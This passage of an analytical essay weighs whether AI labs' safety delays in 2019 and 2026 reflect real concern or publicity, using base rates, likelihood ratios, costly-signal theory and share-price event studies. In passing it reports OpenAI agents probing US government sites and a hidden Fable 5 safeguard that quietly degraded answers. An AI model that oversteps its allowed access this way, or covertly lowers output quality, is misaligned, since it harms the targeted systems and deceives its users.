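The row on usage caps suggests that the safety and compute problems were both real, because Anthropic imposed both kinds of cap. Only one kind would have favoured one explanation. The row on what changed before release is the most disappointing, since what a lab repairs is usually a good clue to why it delayed. Here the lab had finished two repairs by the same day, and outsiders don't know which it finished first.

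Anthropic's internal use of the model is little help in judging whether safety or a shortage of compute delayed the release. Its stated fear was of attackers outside the company, so it didn't apply to its own staff. Its 24-hour review dealt with a different danger, that the model might do damage on its own. A lab short of chips would also have let its staff use the model, because a few thousand employees need far fewer chips than millions of customers.

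Thompson suggests a second commercial motive that complicates the first row. Anthropic may have preferred trusted partners because it feared that rivals would copy the model by distillation. It had accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fear of copying explains why Anthropic chose its customers so carefully in April, but not why it limited them to security work. It doesn't explain the June split either, because anyone could use Fable 5, including rivals who wanted to copy it.

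### What would settle it

The reason for the delay probably differs between groups of customers. For flat-rate subscribers, a shortage of chips was very likely enough to keep Mythos Preview from them in April, since Anthropic planned to leave even the cheaper Fable 5 on their plans for only two weeks. For people who wanted the model without safeguards, the safety concern was almost certainly decisive, and it was still keeping the unrestricted version from them months later. The public evidence can't settle the question for customers who would have paid by the token for a version with safeguards. They had to wait nine weeks for a version that was both cheaper and safer, and either improvement may have determined the release date.

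The most useful data would be the date when Anthropic could have served a Mythos-class model to paying customers without harming its existing service, and the date when the classifiers passed its tests. If the compute was available first, safety was the deciding reason for the delay between the two dates, but if the classifiers passed first, the reason was a shortage of compute, regardless of the company's explanation.

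Anthropic could establish the first date from records of how busy its chips were each week between February and June, how many chips it added in that time, and how much chip time Mythos Preview and Fable 5 each needed per million tokens. A capacity forecast from March would be better evidence, because staff would have written it to plan the launch, not to win a later argument about motives. If the forecast showed room for a general release in April at $25 and $125, a compute shortage would explain little of the wait for customers who pay by the token. If it showed no room before June, the shortage would be enough to explain their wait, though Anthropic's safety concern would still have been real.

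Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing capacity, so they also have records of how much they provided and when. They are unlikely to volunteer these figures because they are bound by commercial confidentiality and have all invested in Anthropic, but a regulator or a court could ask for them.

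## The charge of publicity, and what timing can show

Some critics of safety delays object only to the publicity that labs get from them. Others make the harsher charge of safety theatre, in which a lab stages a safety measure for an audience but the measure changes little.

### How a warning can pay

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells the public that the model is powerful. Newspapers repeat the claim for free, and customers can't check it because they can't use the model. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the Mythos announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security, 2026), and added that it had worked. OpenAI then described its own new model as just as scary, and Schneier presumed it did so to win back some of the attention.

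A warning can also lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to one's own advantage. Tech Trenches applies the argument to the law that Amodei proposed in November 2026, which would require the most advanced labs to undergo government testing, host an outside evaluator and wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic can afford that after its share sale, while a lab trying to catch up would face the same costs with far less money.

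Finally, a lab gives up little by delaying a release if it releases the model soon afterwards. Anthropic sold a version of Mythos to the public two months after announcing that the model was too dangerous to release. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* adds that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of the announcement. If so, the restriction was breached from the start, although one group with access is a much smaller danger than millions of subscribers.

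In Stratechery, Ben Thompson sympathises with people who see Anthropic's warnings as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing", but he mainly argues that the company's safety measures keep turning out to suit its business. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all customers' data for 30 days, including that of business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks, but Thompson suspects that it will eventually train on them.

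Fable 5 also came with a hidden safeguard that made its answers worse when someone used it to develop advanced language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and said it didn't want to speed up developers with weaker protections. Researchers found the safeguard described in the system card within hours, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and about a day later Anthropic apologised and made it visible. This is better evidence of a competitive motive than any delay, because the safeguard hampered rivals directly, while a delay gives them time to catch up.

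### What the critics concede

Schneier accepts that the new models can turn software flaws into working attacks without human help, and thinks the people panicking are right about the problem. Thompson believes Anthropic's safety reasons are sincere, which is partly why he fears the company. Tech Trenches doesn't think Clark is cynical and writes that intentions are "the one thing a timeline cannot show you". Albergotti, who reported Sacks's attack, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

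These concessions leave a narrower charge, that Anthropic profits from warnings it believes. That is quite plausible, but it does little to explain any particular delay, because a lab that believed its warnings might well have delayed even without the profit.

The argument about smaller rivals has another weakness, because if Anthropic wanted to burden them, it should have lobbied hardest for strict rules in private. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, under the bill only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents, though an Anthropic policy lead later said the company would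 revise that part. Such light rules for everyone support the suspicion that Anthropic's public warnings are partly for show, but they undercut the idea that it is using regulation to crush small labs.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers and investors reward only the caution they can see. SaferAI, a group that grades AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, but the company's valuation kept climbing. Still, the essay rejects the charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. That dispute was about how a customer could use a model, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would give up by delaying one.

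If the essay is right, an outsider should look for restraint that the lab never advertised, because a lab that cared only about its image would have no reason to hold back where nobody was looking.

### GPT-2, the founding case

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the automated production of abuse, spam and phishing. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI at first published only a version with 124 million. It called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. Clark and Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the authors.

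Many academics were scornful. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the next day that researchers saw no reason for OpenAI to withhold the model except to get into the news. The AI researcher Mark Riedl, in a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, called the decision a "win-win-win for OpenAI". He granted the work was good, but said withholding the model inflated its reputation, stopped others from replicating it, and let the company talk about saving the world.

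Others defended OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that researchers had to consider how people would misuse what they published. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also adopted a staged release, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark told the magazine that OpenAI wanted to set a historical example of how to handle high-stakes research. By that account, publicity was part of the purpose, because others had to know about the example to follow it.

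OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It spent part of the nine months studying whether its fears were justified, with help from four universities and research centres.

Researchers at Cornell tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In an early study, 72 percent of one group found the stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected GPT-2's samples. In August OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious. In a later study, the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of ten for credibility. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model, which it thought would add little to what the 774-million-parameter version could already do.

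A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and found that it could produce propaganda for each. To find out whether anyone was trying to misuse the model, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found people discussing misuse but nobody carrying it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They believed that media attention to the announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning probably gave some people the idea. They also admitted that they could not easily observe skilled groups, such as government-sponsored ones.

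By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student in Munich decided not to publish his version after discussing it with researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show it could be done. The delay therefore gave OpenAI at most a few months in which no one else could get a comparable model.

The end of the hold is the most revealing part. In August OpenAI had written that a practical detector of machine-written text would probably need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. In November its best detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which OpenAI said was not accurate enough to use alone. It released the model anyway, having seen little misuse and now thinking the extra danger small. A sceptic can fairly say that no safeguard ended the hold. But OpenAI had kept its promise of a review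 after six months and then released the model roughly when it had said it would, which is consistent with an honest experiment.

### How people read GPT-2 now

OpenAI later came to think it had been too cautious about GPT-2. It began selling access to its next model in June 2020, and about two years later it wrote that people often misused its models "in different forms than we feared most". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the GPT-2 decision as an example of "outsized caution" and links it to an earlier belief that very powerful AI would arrive suddenly, so that treating a weak system as dangerous was a way to practice for that moment.

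Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to this account. In March 2025 he called the launch "100% consistent" with the company's current approach of releasing models step by step and learning from each one (Fortune, 2025). He accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. How people remember the decision affects Brundage's reputation, and OpenAI has an interest in making its present policy look like progress. Brundage has the stronger case on the facts, because OpenAI did publish four versions in turn and share findings along the way.

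A month later, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its safety framework. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 over broadly the same fear. It may have learned from experience that the danger was smaller than it had thought, or it may have found the category inconvenient once rivals were selling far better models. The change came six years after GPT-2, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI believed in 2019.

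### Whether a harm that never came proves anything

The outcome of GPT-2's release alone does little to show whether OpenAI's warnings were sincere. No flood of fake news followed, and people often cite this as proof that AI labs' warnings are insincere. But OpenAI may have been wrong in good faith, the delay and the warnings may have helped prevent the harm, or OpenAI may never have believed in the danger.

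A likelihood ratio makes this precise. It is the probability of a piece of evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Suppose sincere warnings of this kind come true 20 percent of the time, and insincere ones, which are right only by luck, 5 percent of the time. Then no harm follows 80 percent of sincere warnings and 95 percent of insincere ones. If no harm follows a warning, the likelihood ratio in favour of insincerity is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.2, so someone who began with even odds would put the chance of insincerity at 54 percent.

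A long run of false alarms would be stronger evidence, because a sincere lab should learn from its mistakes. At the same rates, ten warnings in a row without harm would give a ratio of about 5.6. But the warnings would have to be similar, and Anthropic's warning about Mythos differs from OpenAI's about GPT-2 because outsiders could check some of the flaws Mythos found. The calculation also unfairly counts a warning as a false alarm when it led people to prevent the harm.

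OpenAI's actions in 2019 are better evidence of its sincerity. It paid for a study of the dangers, gave outsiders access to the model so they could look for harm, and published results that supported its critics as well as some that supported it. It also ended its first and last announcements with a line about hiring, so it evidently knew the attention was useful. But a company indifferent to the danger could have had the headlines in February without doing most of this research.

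### The 2026 calendar

Tech Trenches makes the fullest argument from timing. It claims that all of Anthropic's 2026 warnings fell near a launch or a financing event. Outsiders can check this because Anthropic's announcements and filings have public dates.

Four warnings stand out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* dates the first to April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the second to June 4, when the company published the paper "When AI builds itself" and called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on September 12, and its second part on November 30.

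The two Tech Trenches posts and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also supply the company events:

- Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round on February 12 and announced a $65 billion round on May 28.
- It filed a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1 and the public version on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19.
- It launched Fable 5 on June 9, Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

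| Warning | Nearest company event | Days apart |
|---|---|---|
| April 7, Mythos Preview | Funding round, May 28 | 51 |
| June 4, "When AI builds itself" | Draft S-1, June 1 | 3 |
| September 12, first pacing essay | Opus 5.5, September 22 | 10 |
| November 30, second pacing essay | Shares begin trading, November 19 | 11 |

The April warning was part of a product announcement, so a critic could put zero in the first row. But a warning about a model has to come at about the time the company reveals the model, whether or not the company is sincere.

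Tech Trenches also writes that the warnings and the fundraising keep falling "in the same week". That is true of one of the four warnings, the June paper.

### How often chance would produce the pattern

Before reading anything into a coincidence, an outsider needs to know its base rate, which is how often it would happen by chance. Suppose a company has 20 notable events a year, spread at random, and we count a warning as suspicious if it falls within ten days of any of them. The 21-day window around the warning (ten days on each side plus the day itself) will contain an average of 20 × 21 ÷ 365 events, or 1.15. The probability that it contains none is *e* to the power of −1.15, or 0.32, so a warning issued on an arbitrary day has a 68 percent chance of looking suspicious.

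With eight events, the average falls to 0.46 and the chance to 37 percent. Anthropic's eight events in 2026 were close together, so their windows overlap and cover 120 days, or 33 percent of the year.

Two of the four warnings, in June and September, fall inside those windows. If four warnings were issued on random days, at least two would fall inside the windows about 40 percent of the time, so this overlap is unremarkable. If we count only the five financing events, a warning issued on a random day has about a 25 percent chance of a match. We should then expect about one match among the four warnings, which is what we find.

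The result depends heavily on the size of the window. With a window of 11 days on each side, the November essay also counts, and four random warnings would produce three or more matches only about 13 percent of the time. But the difference between 10 days and 11 has no bearing on Anthropic's motives. Critics who choose the window after seeing the dates can usually make the pattern look impressive, and defenders can usually make it look accidental.

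The list of events is just as easy to adjust. Eight is too few, since Anthropic launched other models in 2026 and signed several large deals for computing capacity. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding the company's shares to its global indexes on November 30. If that event counts, the November essay has a match on the same day. But a fair critic would then have to count every event of similar importance that year, which would bring the total closer to 20 and the base rate closer to 68 percent.

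A warning may coincide with a launch by chance, but sincere warnings should also cluster around launches because labs learn about new dangers by building new models. A warning near a funding round is somewhat more suspicious because a test result doesn't depend on when investors pay. Even then, a striking new model may both alarm its makers and attract money.

A single match is weak evidence of deliberate timing. Suppose a lab that times its warnings for effect would put 90 percent of them within ten days of an event. With 20 events a year, a lab that doesn't time its warnings would still match 68 percent of the time, so a match favours deliberate timing by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. With eight events, the ratio is 2.4. Critics who list the matches usually leave out the misses, which are much stronger evidence in the other direction. With eight events, a lab that times its warnings would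 miss only 10 percent of the time, while a lab that doesn't would miss 63 percent of the time.

### Whether the timing helped

A warning near a share sale supports the publicity explanation only if it could be expected to help the sale. In September many people expected the opposite. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, published two days after the first pacing essay, reports speculation that Anthropic would have to amend its confidential filing and that its bankers might lower the valuation or postpone the listing. Altman said the same weekend that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. His remark was partly a dig at a rival, and Brad Gerstner, an Anthropic investor, insisted that the market could price risk. But an executive who cared only about the share price would probably have kept quiet until after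 the listing. So the September essay counts slightly against the publicity explanation, although Tech Trenches lists it as part of the pattern.

It also matters whether the lab could choose the date. Axios dates OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in to July 21. An incident prompted that disclosure, so its date is weak evidence about publicity. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Amodei described the November delay as a precaution that no incident had caused. Anthropic could therefore have published the second essay in almost any week, so its date is better evidence about motive than the date of OpenAI's disclosure.

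A company can decide on a delay well before announcing it, however. Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in its public S-1 on October 26, 35 days before the November 30 essay. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and said it had made the choice "recently". Whatever the essay's timing shows about Anthropic's wish for attention, the company had decided on the delay before its shares began trading.

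### Timing that would be stronger evidence

Some timing would be much harder to explain by chance, such as a delay that ends when a rival launches. Suppose a lab says it will hold a model until a new misuse classifier is ready, then releases it with the classifier unfinished two days after a rival launches a similar model. If rivals make 12 important launches a year, a release on a random day has a 12 percent chance of falling on the day of a launch or in the three days after it. If a lab that was waiting for commercial reasons would release in that window half the time, the likelihood ratio is about 4, three times the ratio for a warning near one of 20 company events.

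Even a release that follows a rival's can have an innocent explanation, because withholding a model protects fewer people once a rival sells a comparable one. OpenAI raised this point in May 2019, when it listed the likelihood that others would replicate GPT-2 among the factors in its decisions. The evidence against a lab is therefore strongest when the lab never mentioned rivals beforehand and released the model without the safeguard it had said it was waiting for.

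A safety explanation looks like damage control if it appears only after somebody leaks a missed date. A lab that delayed out of caution has an attractive story and usually a reason to tell it early. The content of the leak also matters. The Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra already described the model's unsafe behaviour, so OpenAI didn't invent the safety problem in reply to the newspaper, although it confirmed the delay only that day.

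The leaked Mythos draft is similar but less helpful. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft warned of the danger before Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic therefore hadn't made up the warning to explain why it was withholding the model from the public. But the draft was meant for publication, so it shows only what the company planned to tell the public. An internal message from the same weeks, in which staff argued about whether to hold the model back, would be much better evidence of Anthropic's reasons.

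## Measuring what the delay cost the company

Even if a lab chose to delay a model, the delay may have cost it little and earned it valuable praise, so an outsider has to estimate what the company gave up. Economists call an act a costly signal if it shows intent because someone without that intent would find it too expensive.

### From diplomas to delays

The idea comes from Michael Spence (1973), who asked in *Job Market Signaling* what an employer can learn from a degree. In his example, some workers produce twice as much as others, but employers can't tell them apart before hiring. They pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Studying is twice as hard for the less productive workers, so the effort of the required course might be as bad as losing 1.5 in pay for them and 0.75 for the others. The degree raises pay by 1, so only the productive workers study. Employers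 can then treat the diploma as evidence of productivity, even if the course taught nothing useful.

The diploma works as a signal because it costs the two groups different amounts. If everyone could earn it for 0.75, everyone would, and employers would learn nothing from it.

A delay costs a lab about the same in lost sales whether or not it worries about the harm, but a worried lab also values avoiding that harm. Let C be the cost of the delay, B the gain from being thought careful, and V the value the lab itself puts on the harm averted. Delaying is worthwhile when B + V is greater than C. An indifferent lab has a V of zero, so it delays only if B is greater than C. If a lab delays even though C is greater than B, V must be at least C − B.

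Suppose a lab loses $50 million for every week it holds back a model. If it waits six weeks, C is $300 million, and the verdict depends on B.

| Gain from being thought careful (B) | What an indifferent lab would make by delaying | Least value the lab must put on the harm (V) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | −$200 million | $200 million |
| $200 million | −$100 million | $100 million |
| $350 million | +$50 million | Zero, so the delay reveals nothing |

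The lab in the last row may still be sincere. A lab worried about safety would also delay when delaying was profitable, so a profitable delay doesn't show whether its motive was safety or profit.

The length of a delay also matters, because the cost grows every week while most of the praise comes with the announcement. A lab indifferent to safety would do best to announce a short delay, get the praise and then release the model. The later weeks of a long delay, after press coverage has faded, are therefore the most informative about the lab's motives.

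The calculation assumes that the lab could have released the model on time and that people would have bought it. If the chips needed to serve the model arrived six weeks late, waiting those six weeks cost the lab nothing, so C is zero however much the model would have earned. If the model was poor, an early release might even have damaged the brand. An outsider therefore has to test these other explanations for the delay before estimating C, or the estimate will be too high.

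V includes self-interest as well as concern for strangers, because a lab may want to avoid a disaster that would bring lawsuits or ruin its reputation. So a high V shows that the lab took the danger seriously, but not that its motives were unselfish.

### Who supplies the reward

B depends on how much other people reward caution. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes how outsiders' demands for accountability and AI companies' visible conduct affect each other through a system that includes the companies, workers, governments, universities and think tanks. A lab may therefore gain from a delay in several ways at once, for example by keeping researchers who would otherwise resign, winning a cautious corporate customer and persuading a senator to leave it alone.

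This makes B larger when the public is worried. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, lawmakers and journalists were watching labs closely, so a two-week pause probably earned more goodwill than it would have in 2022. That made the pause weaker evidence that a lab was concerned about safety. A high B gives labs more reason to be careful, but it also makes it harder to tell which ones are sincere.

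### Four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The report is mainly for governments that want to judge one another's intentions, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release language models. Its definition is broader than Spence's because it includes promises that would harm the sender if broken.

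The report distinguishes four kinds of cost. The last column of the table adds an example of each from a release delay.

| Kind | When the sender pays | CSET's example | Example in a release delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test AI models | Publishing a threshold that would stop a release |
| Sunk cost | At the start, for good | Large investments in testing facilities | Paying for a test site that has no other use |
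| Instalment cost | Over time | Continuing verification | Losing sales each week |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Investments in models that people can interpret more easily | Building a misuse classifier that later lets the lab sell the model |

Reducible costs, which the lab can later recover, are the least convincing evidence of concern for safety. A lab indifferent to safety would also build a classifier if it attracted banks and hospitals that would not otherwise buy the model. A lab that ties its hands with a public commitment loses nothing unless it breaks that commitment and somebody notices and cares.

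CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional. A lab may give up a lot of money without intending it as a signal. This makes its motives easier to judge, because an act that nobody was meant to see can't have been for show.

### The first Claude

Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot is the best-known example in the report. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, the day GPT-4 came out. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay published that month, Anthropic explained that it was now offering Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

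Imbrie, Daniels and Toner read Anthropic's delay as a costly signal of restraint, paid in instalments, because the company gave up revenue it might have earned. They argued that by waiting until another company had a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the hurried corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off among its rivals.

They contrasted this with OpenAI, which had published a long and frank system card for GPT-4. They counted the card as a costly signal too, but thought the release of ChatGPT less than four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a modest research preview, yet other companies rushed to catch up, speeding up or bypassing their own safety reviews.

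Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly objected to the comparison. She was criticising her own company, so she can hardly have been trying to flatter it, but a director who distrusts her chief executive may also judge him harshly. The comparison is a little uneven because a system card shows that a company looked for dangers, while a delay shows that it gave something up, and a company can easily do one without the other.

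Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also noticed that hardly anybody had heard about Anthropic's restraint, because the company explained it in the middle of a long document. They considered this a failure of signalling, but it helps anyone trying to judge Anthropic's motives. A company that delays a product and barely mentions it can't have expected much public praise, so B was small, at least as far as the public was concerned.

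### What Anthropic had promised, and to whom

However, a smaller audience may have mattered more to Anthropic than the public did. In 2022 it was a young company looking for money and staff, and many of the people it wanted to attract were afraid of an AI race.

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of model capability. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke with Amodei in October 2022 and came away with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build models as good as anyone's for research but sell only second-best ones until a rival had caught up.

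In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat its rivals on most common benchmarks. Some people accused the company of breaking what they thought was a promise. Some Anthropic employees replied that there had never been an explicit commitment, only something like a strategic priority at the time. Anthropic had written in its *Core Views* essay that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but that wish set no limit on what it would sell.

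Anthropic's defenders think its critics mistook an intention for a promise. That is plausible for a single conversation, but less so when several people spoke to Amodei or his staff separately and came away with much the same idea, which also helped Anthropic raise money. The public record can't show whether Amodei made a promise, was careless or was misunderstood.

The dispute matters for the cost test even if Anthropic made no promise. If investors and recruits chose Anthropic partly because they believed it would hold back, then holding back Claude brought the company a private reward. We can't treat B as close to zero just because newspapers ignored the delay.

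It is also hard to tell from the early models whether Anthropic was following such a policy. Claude 2, released in July 2023, was weaker than GPT-4, but that would be true whether Anthropic was choosing to sell only second-best models or could not build anything better.

### How much the first delay cost

A small company has less to lose from a delay. Anthropic had few customers in 2022, and the $580 million it raised that April meant it did not need Claude's revenue to survive. It might also have struggled to serve millions of users if it had launched first. These points suggest a low C, in which case even a modest private reward could explain the delay.

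C, the cost of the delay, depends on what the company expected to lose when it made the decision. C looks enormous in hindsight because ChatGPT became a household name and Claude did not, and Anthropic might have had that advantage if it had launched in the summer of 2022. But few people then expected a chatbot to become a mass product, and even OpenAI was surprised. ChatGPT's later success therefore doesn't show that Anthropic knowingly gave up a fortune.

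Nobody outside Anthropic has seen a 2022 forecast of what Claude would earn. The company also gave no planned release date, so the length of the delay is uncertain. Without either number, CSET's reading is a reasonable interpretation of the decision, but it doesn't measure what the delay cost.

Anthropic's later conduct weakens the interpretation further. By 2024 it was selling some of the best models available, so it no longer waited for others to go first. One explanation is that C had grown with the business until it exceeded B + V. Another is that V had fallen, because one company staying out would hardly slow a race that was already under way. Both are consistent with sincere concern in 2022, but the first means that a large enough commercial cost could outweigh that concern, and that it did so within two years.

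### Putting a figure on the cost

An outsider can estimate the cost of the delay, C, from the company's lost revenue, its lost lead over competitors, and the staff and chips it diverted. C excludes the cost of training the model, because the company has already spent that money and would have spent the same amount whether it released the model in March or May.

The revenue lost to a delay is usually much smaller than it first appears. Suppose a new model would bring in $90 million a week, or $540 million over a six-week delay. If $60 million of the weekly total would come from customers who keep paying for the older model in the meantime, the lab loses only $30 million a week in revenue. If the lab would have spent half of that $30 million on serving customers, it loses $15 million a week in profit, or $90 million over the six weeks. Customers who leave for a rival and never come back add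 to the loss, and losing them may well cost more than the six weeks of lost profit.

For a listed company, quarterly reports give some of these numbers, and revenue growth after earlier launches gives a rough guide to the rest. The prospectus is less useful because companies list nearly every conceivable risk in it. Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic's warning in its S-1 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", but a warning without a figure can't show that C was large.

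A delay to pretraining doesn't reduce sales at the time. The lab loses sales later if the finished model is late, but it may make up some of the weeks by tuning faster or testing less. An outsider should therefore compare release dates, which may mean waiting most of a year.

A lab's lead over rivals can be measured in weeks. Suppose a lab planned to release the best model on the market on March 3, and a rival releases an equally good one on June 2. A six-week delay would cut the lab's lead from 13 weeks to seven. The lab can charge more and attract customers who want the best model while it leads, so the delay would remove nearly half of its most profitable period. This loss overlaps with lost revenue, so counting both in full would overstate C.

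A delay only costs a lab its lead if rivals keep working, as Anthropic did when OpenAI slowed down in August 2026.

Staff and chips are the easiest items to price. If 150 engineers who each cost $20,000 a week spend six weeks on security, that costs $18 million, plus the value of the work they would otherwise have done. For chips, OpenAI has published an estimate that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the work it covers. OpenAI pays this cost for as long as the monitoring runs and will not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The figure applies only to monitored work, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of OpenAI's chips are now used for safety.

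### Reading the cost from the share price

Investors have a strong reason to estimate the cost of a delay correctly, and the share price combines their estimates. Economists extract this information with an event study, which compares how a share moved around an announcement with how it would normally have moved. The steps are:

1. Find the day on which investors first learned of the delay. If the news leaked on Monday and the company confirmed it on Thursday, the event is on Monday.
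2. Choose a short window around that day, often two or three trading days.
3. Use an earlier period, typically 100 to 250 trading days, to estimate how the share usually moves with the market.
4. Subtract the return this predicts from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return.
5. Compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily noise, then multiply it by the company's market value to express it in dollars.

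Suppose a lab worth $400 billion announces a delay, and its share price falls 3.1 percent on a day when the market falls 0.5 percent. The share usually moves 1.4 times as much as the market, so we would expect a fall of 0.7 percent. The remaining 2.4 percent fall, or about $9.6 billion, is the abnormal return. But one announcement rarely gives a clear answer. If the share often moves 2 percent in a day for no visible reason, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of $25 billion and a gain of $6 billion.

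Researchers reduce the noise by averaging over many announcements. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 companies that had publicly announced product delays and found that they lost an average of 5.25 percent of their market value. If each share price had daily noise of 4 percent, the average over 101 companies would be uncertain by only about 0.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain a fall of that size. In a 2008 follow-up, they found that delays also hurt profitability.

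These results make it reasonable to start by assuming that a delay is expensive, but they don't apply directly to a safety delay. For the imaginary lab above, a 5.25 percent fall would be $21 billion, far more than a few weeks of lost sales. Much of the fall in such cases probably comes from what investors infer about the company, such as that its engineers are struggling. When a lab says that its model is too dangerous to release, investors may infer that the model is unusually powerful and buy the shares.

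For the same reason, the share price doesn't measure only C. It also reflects the reward for seeming careful, lower expected legal costs and any news about the model. If we could strip out the news, the remainder would be close to B − C, the quantity the test uses. A clear fall would then suggest that investors thought the delay cost more than the praise was worth, but the company's executives may have estimated this differently when they made the decision.

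Other events around the same time can also distort the measurement. Companies often announce delays along with quarterly results, or in the week that a rival launches a product. At a large, diversified company such as Google, one late model may be too small a part of the business to move the share price.

The cost of a delay is even harder to judge from the share price of a recently listed company. Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest on record, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but its shares had traded for only six days when it announced the training delay. That is too short a period to establish how the share price normally moves, and the roughly 7 percent rise on the day of the announcement coincided with compulsory buying by index funds.

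OpenAI has no share price to study, and the effect of a pause would be too small to detect in the share price of Microsoft, the part-owner that SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* suggests investors look at. Suppose OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, and Microsoft is worth $3 trillion and owns a quarter of OpenAI. If a pause cut OpenAI's value by 2 percent, Microsoft would lose $5 billion, or 0.17 percent of its own value. Shares like Microsoft's often move several times that much in a day for unrelated reasons.

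### What OpenAI's September pause cost

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its restrictions had come at great cost and had delayed its frontier research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November after the second pause, acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Both statements are probably true, but they don't show that the cost was greater than the benefit to OpenAI.

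The September pause stopped training and internal use of the most capable models for between four and 11 days. It seems to have had little effect on immediate revenue, because OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol during the pause, on September 29. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for the full 11 days would have cost about $53 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, though OpenAI could have reduced the loss by using them to serve customers. The loss of research time is harder to estimate. Staff who rely on AI agents for much of their work had to do without the best ones while rivals kept working.

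The reward for pausing was unusually large that week. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came just hours after the company disclosed the government incidents, while lawmakers were pressing labs to slow down. A company with no concern for safety could easily have judged a short pause worthwhile. The pause therefore fails the cost test, because nobody can show that it cost OpenAI more than the company stood to gain. The close match between the fault and OpenAI's repairs remains better evidence of its motive.

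Condon also reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. If it does, the costs will add up while each new pause gets less attention, so a fourth or fifth pause would be better evidence of concern about safety than the second.

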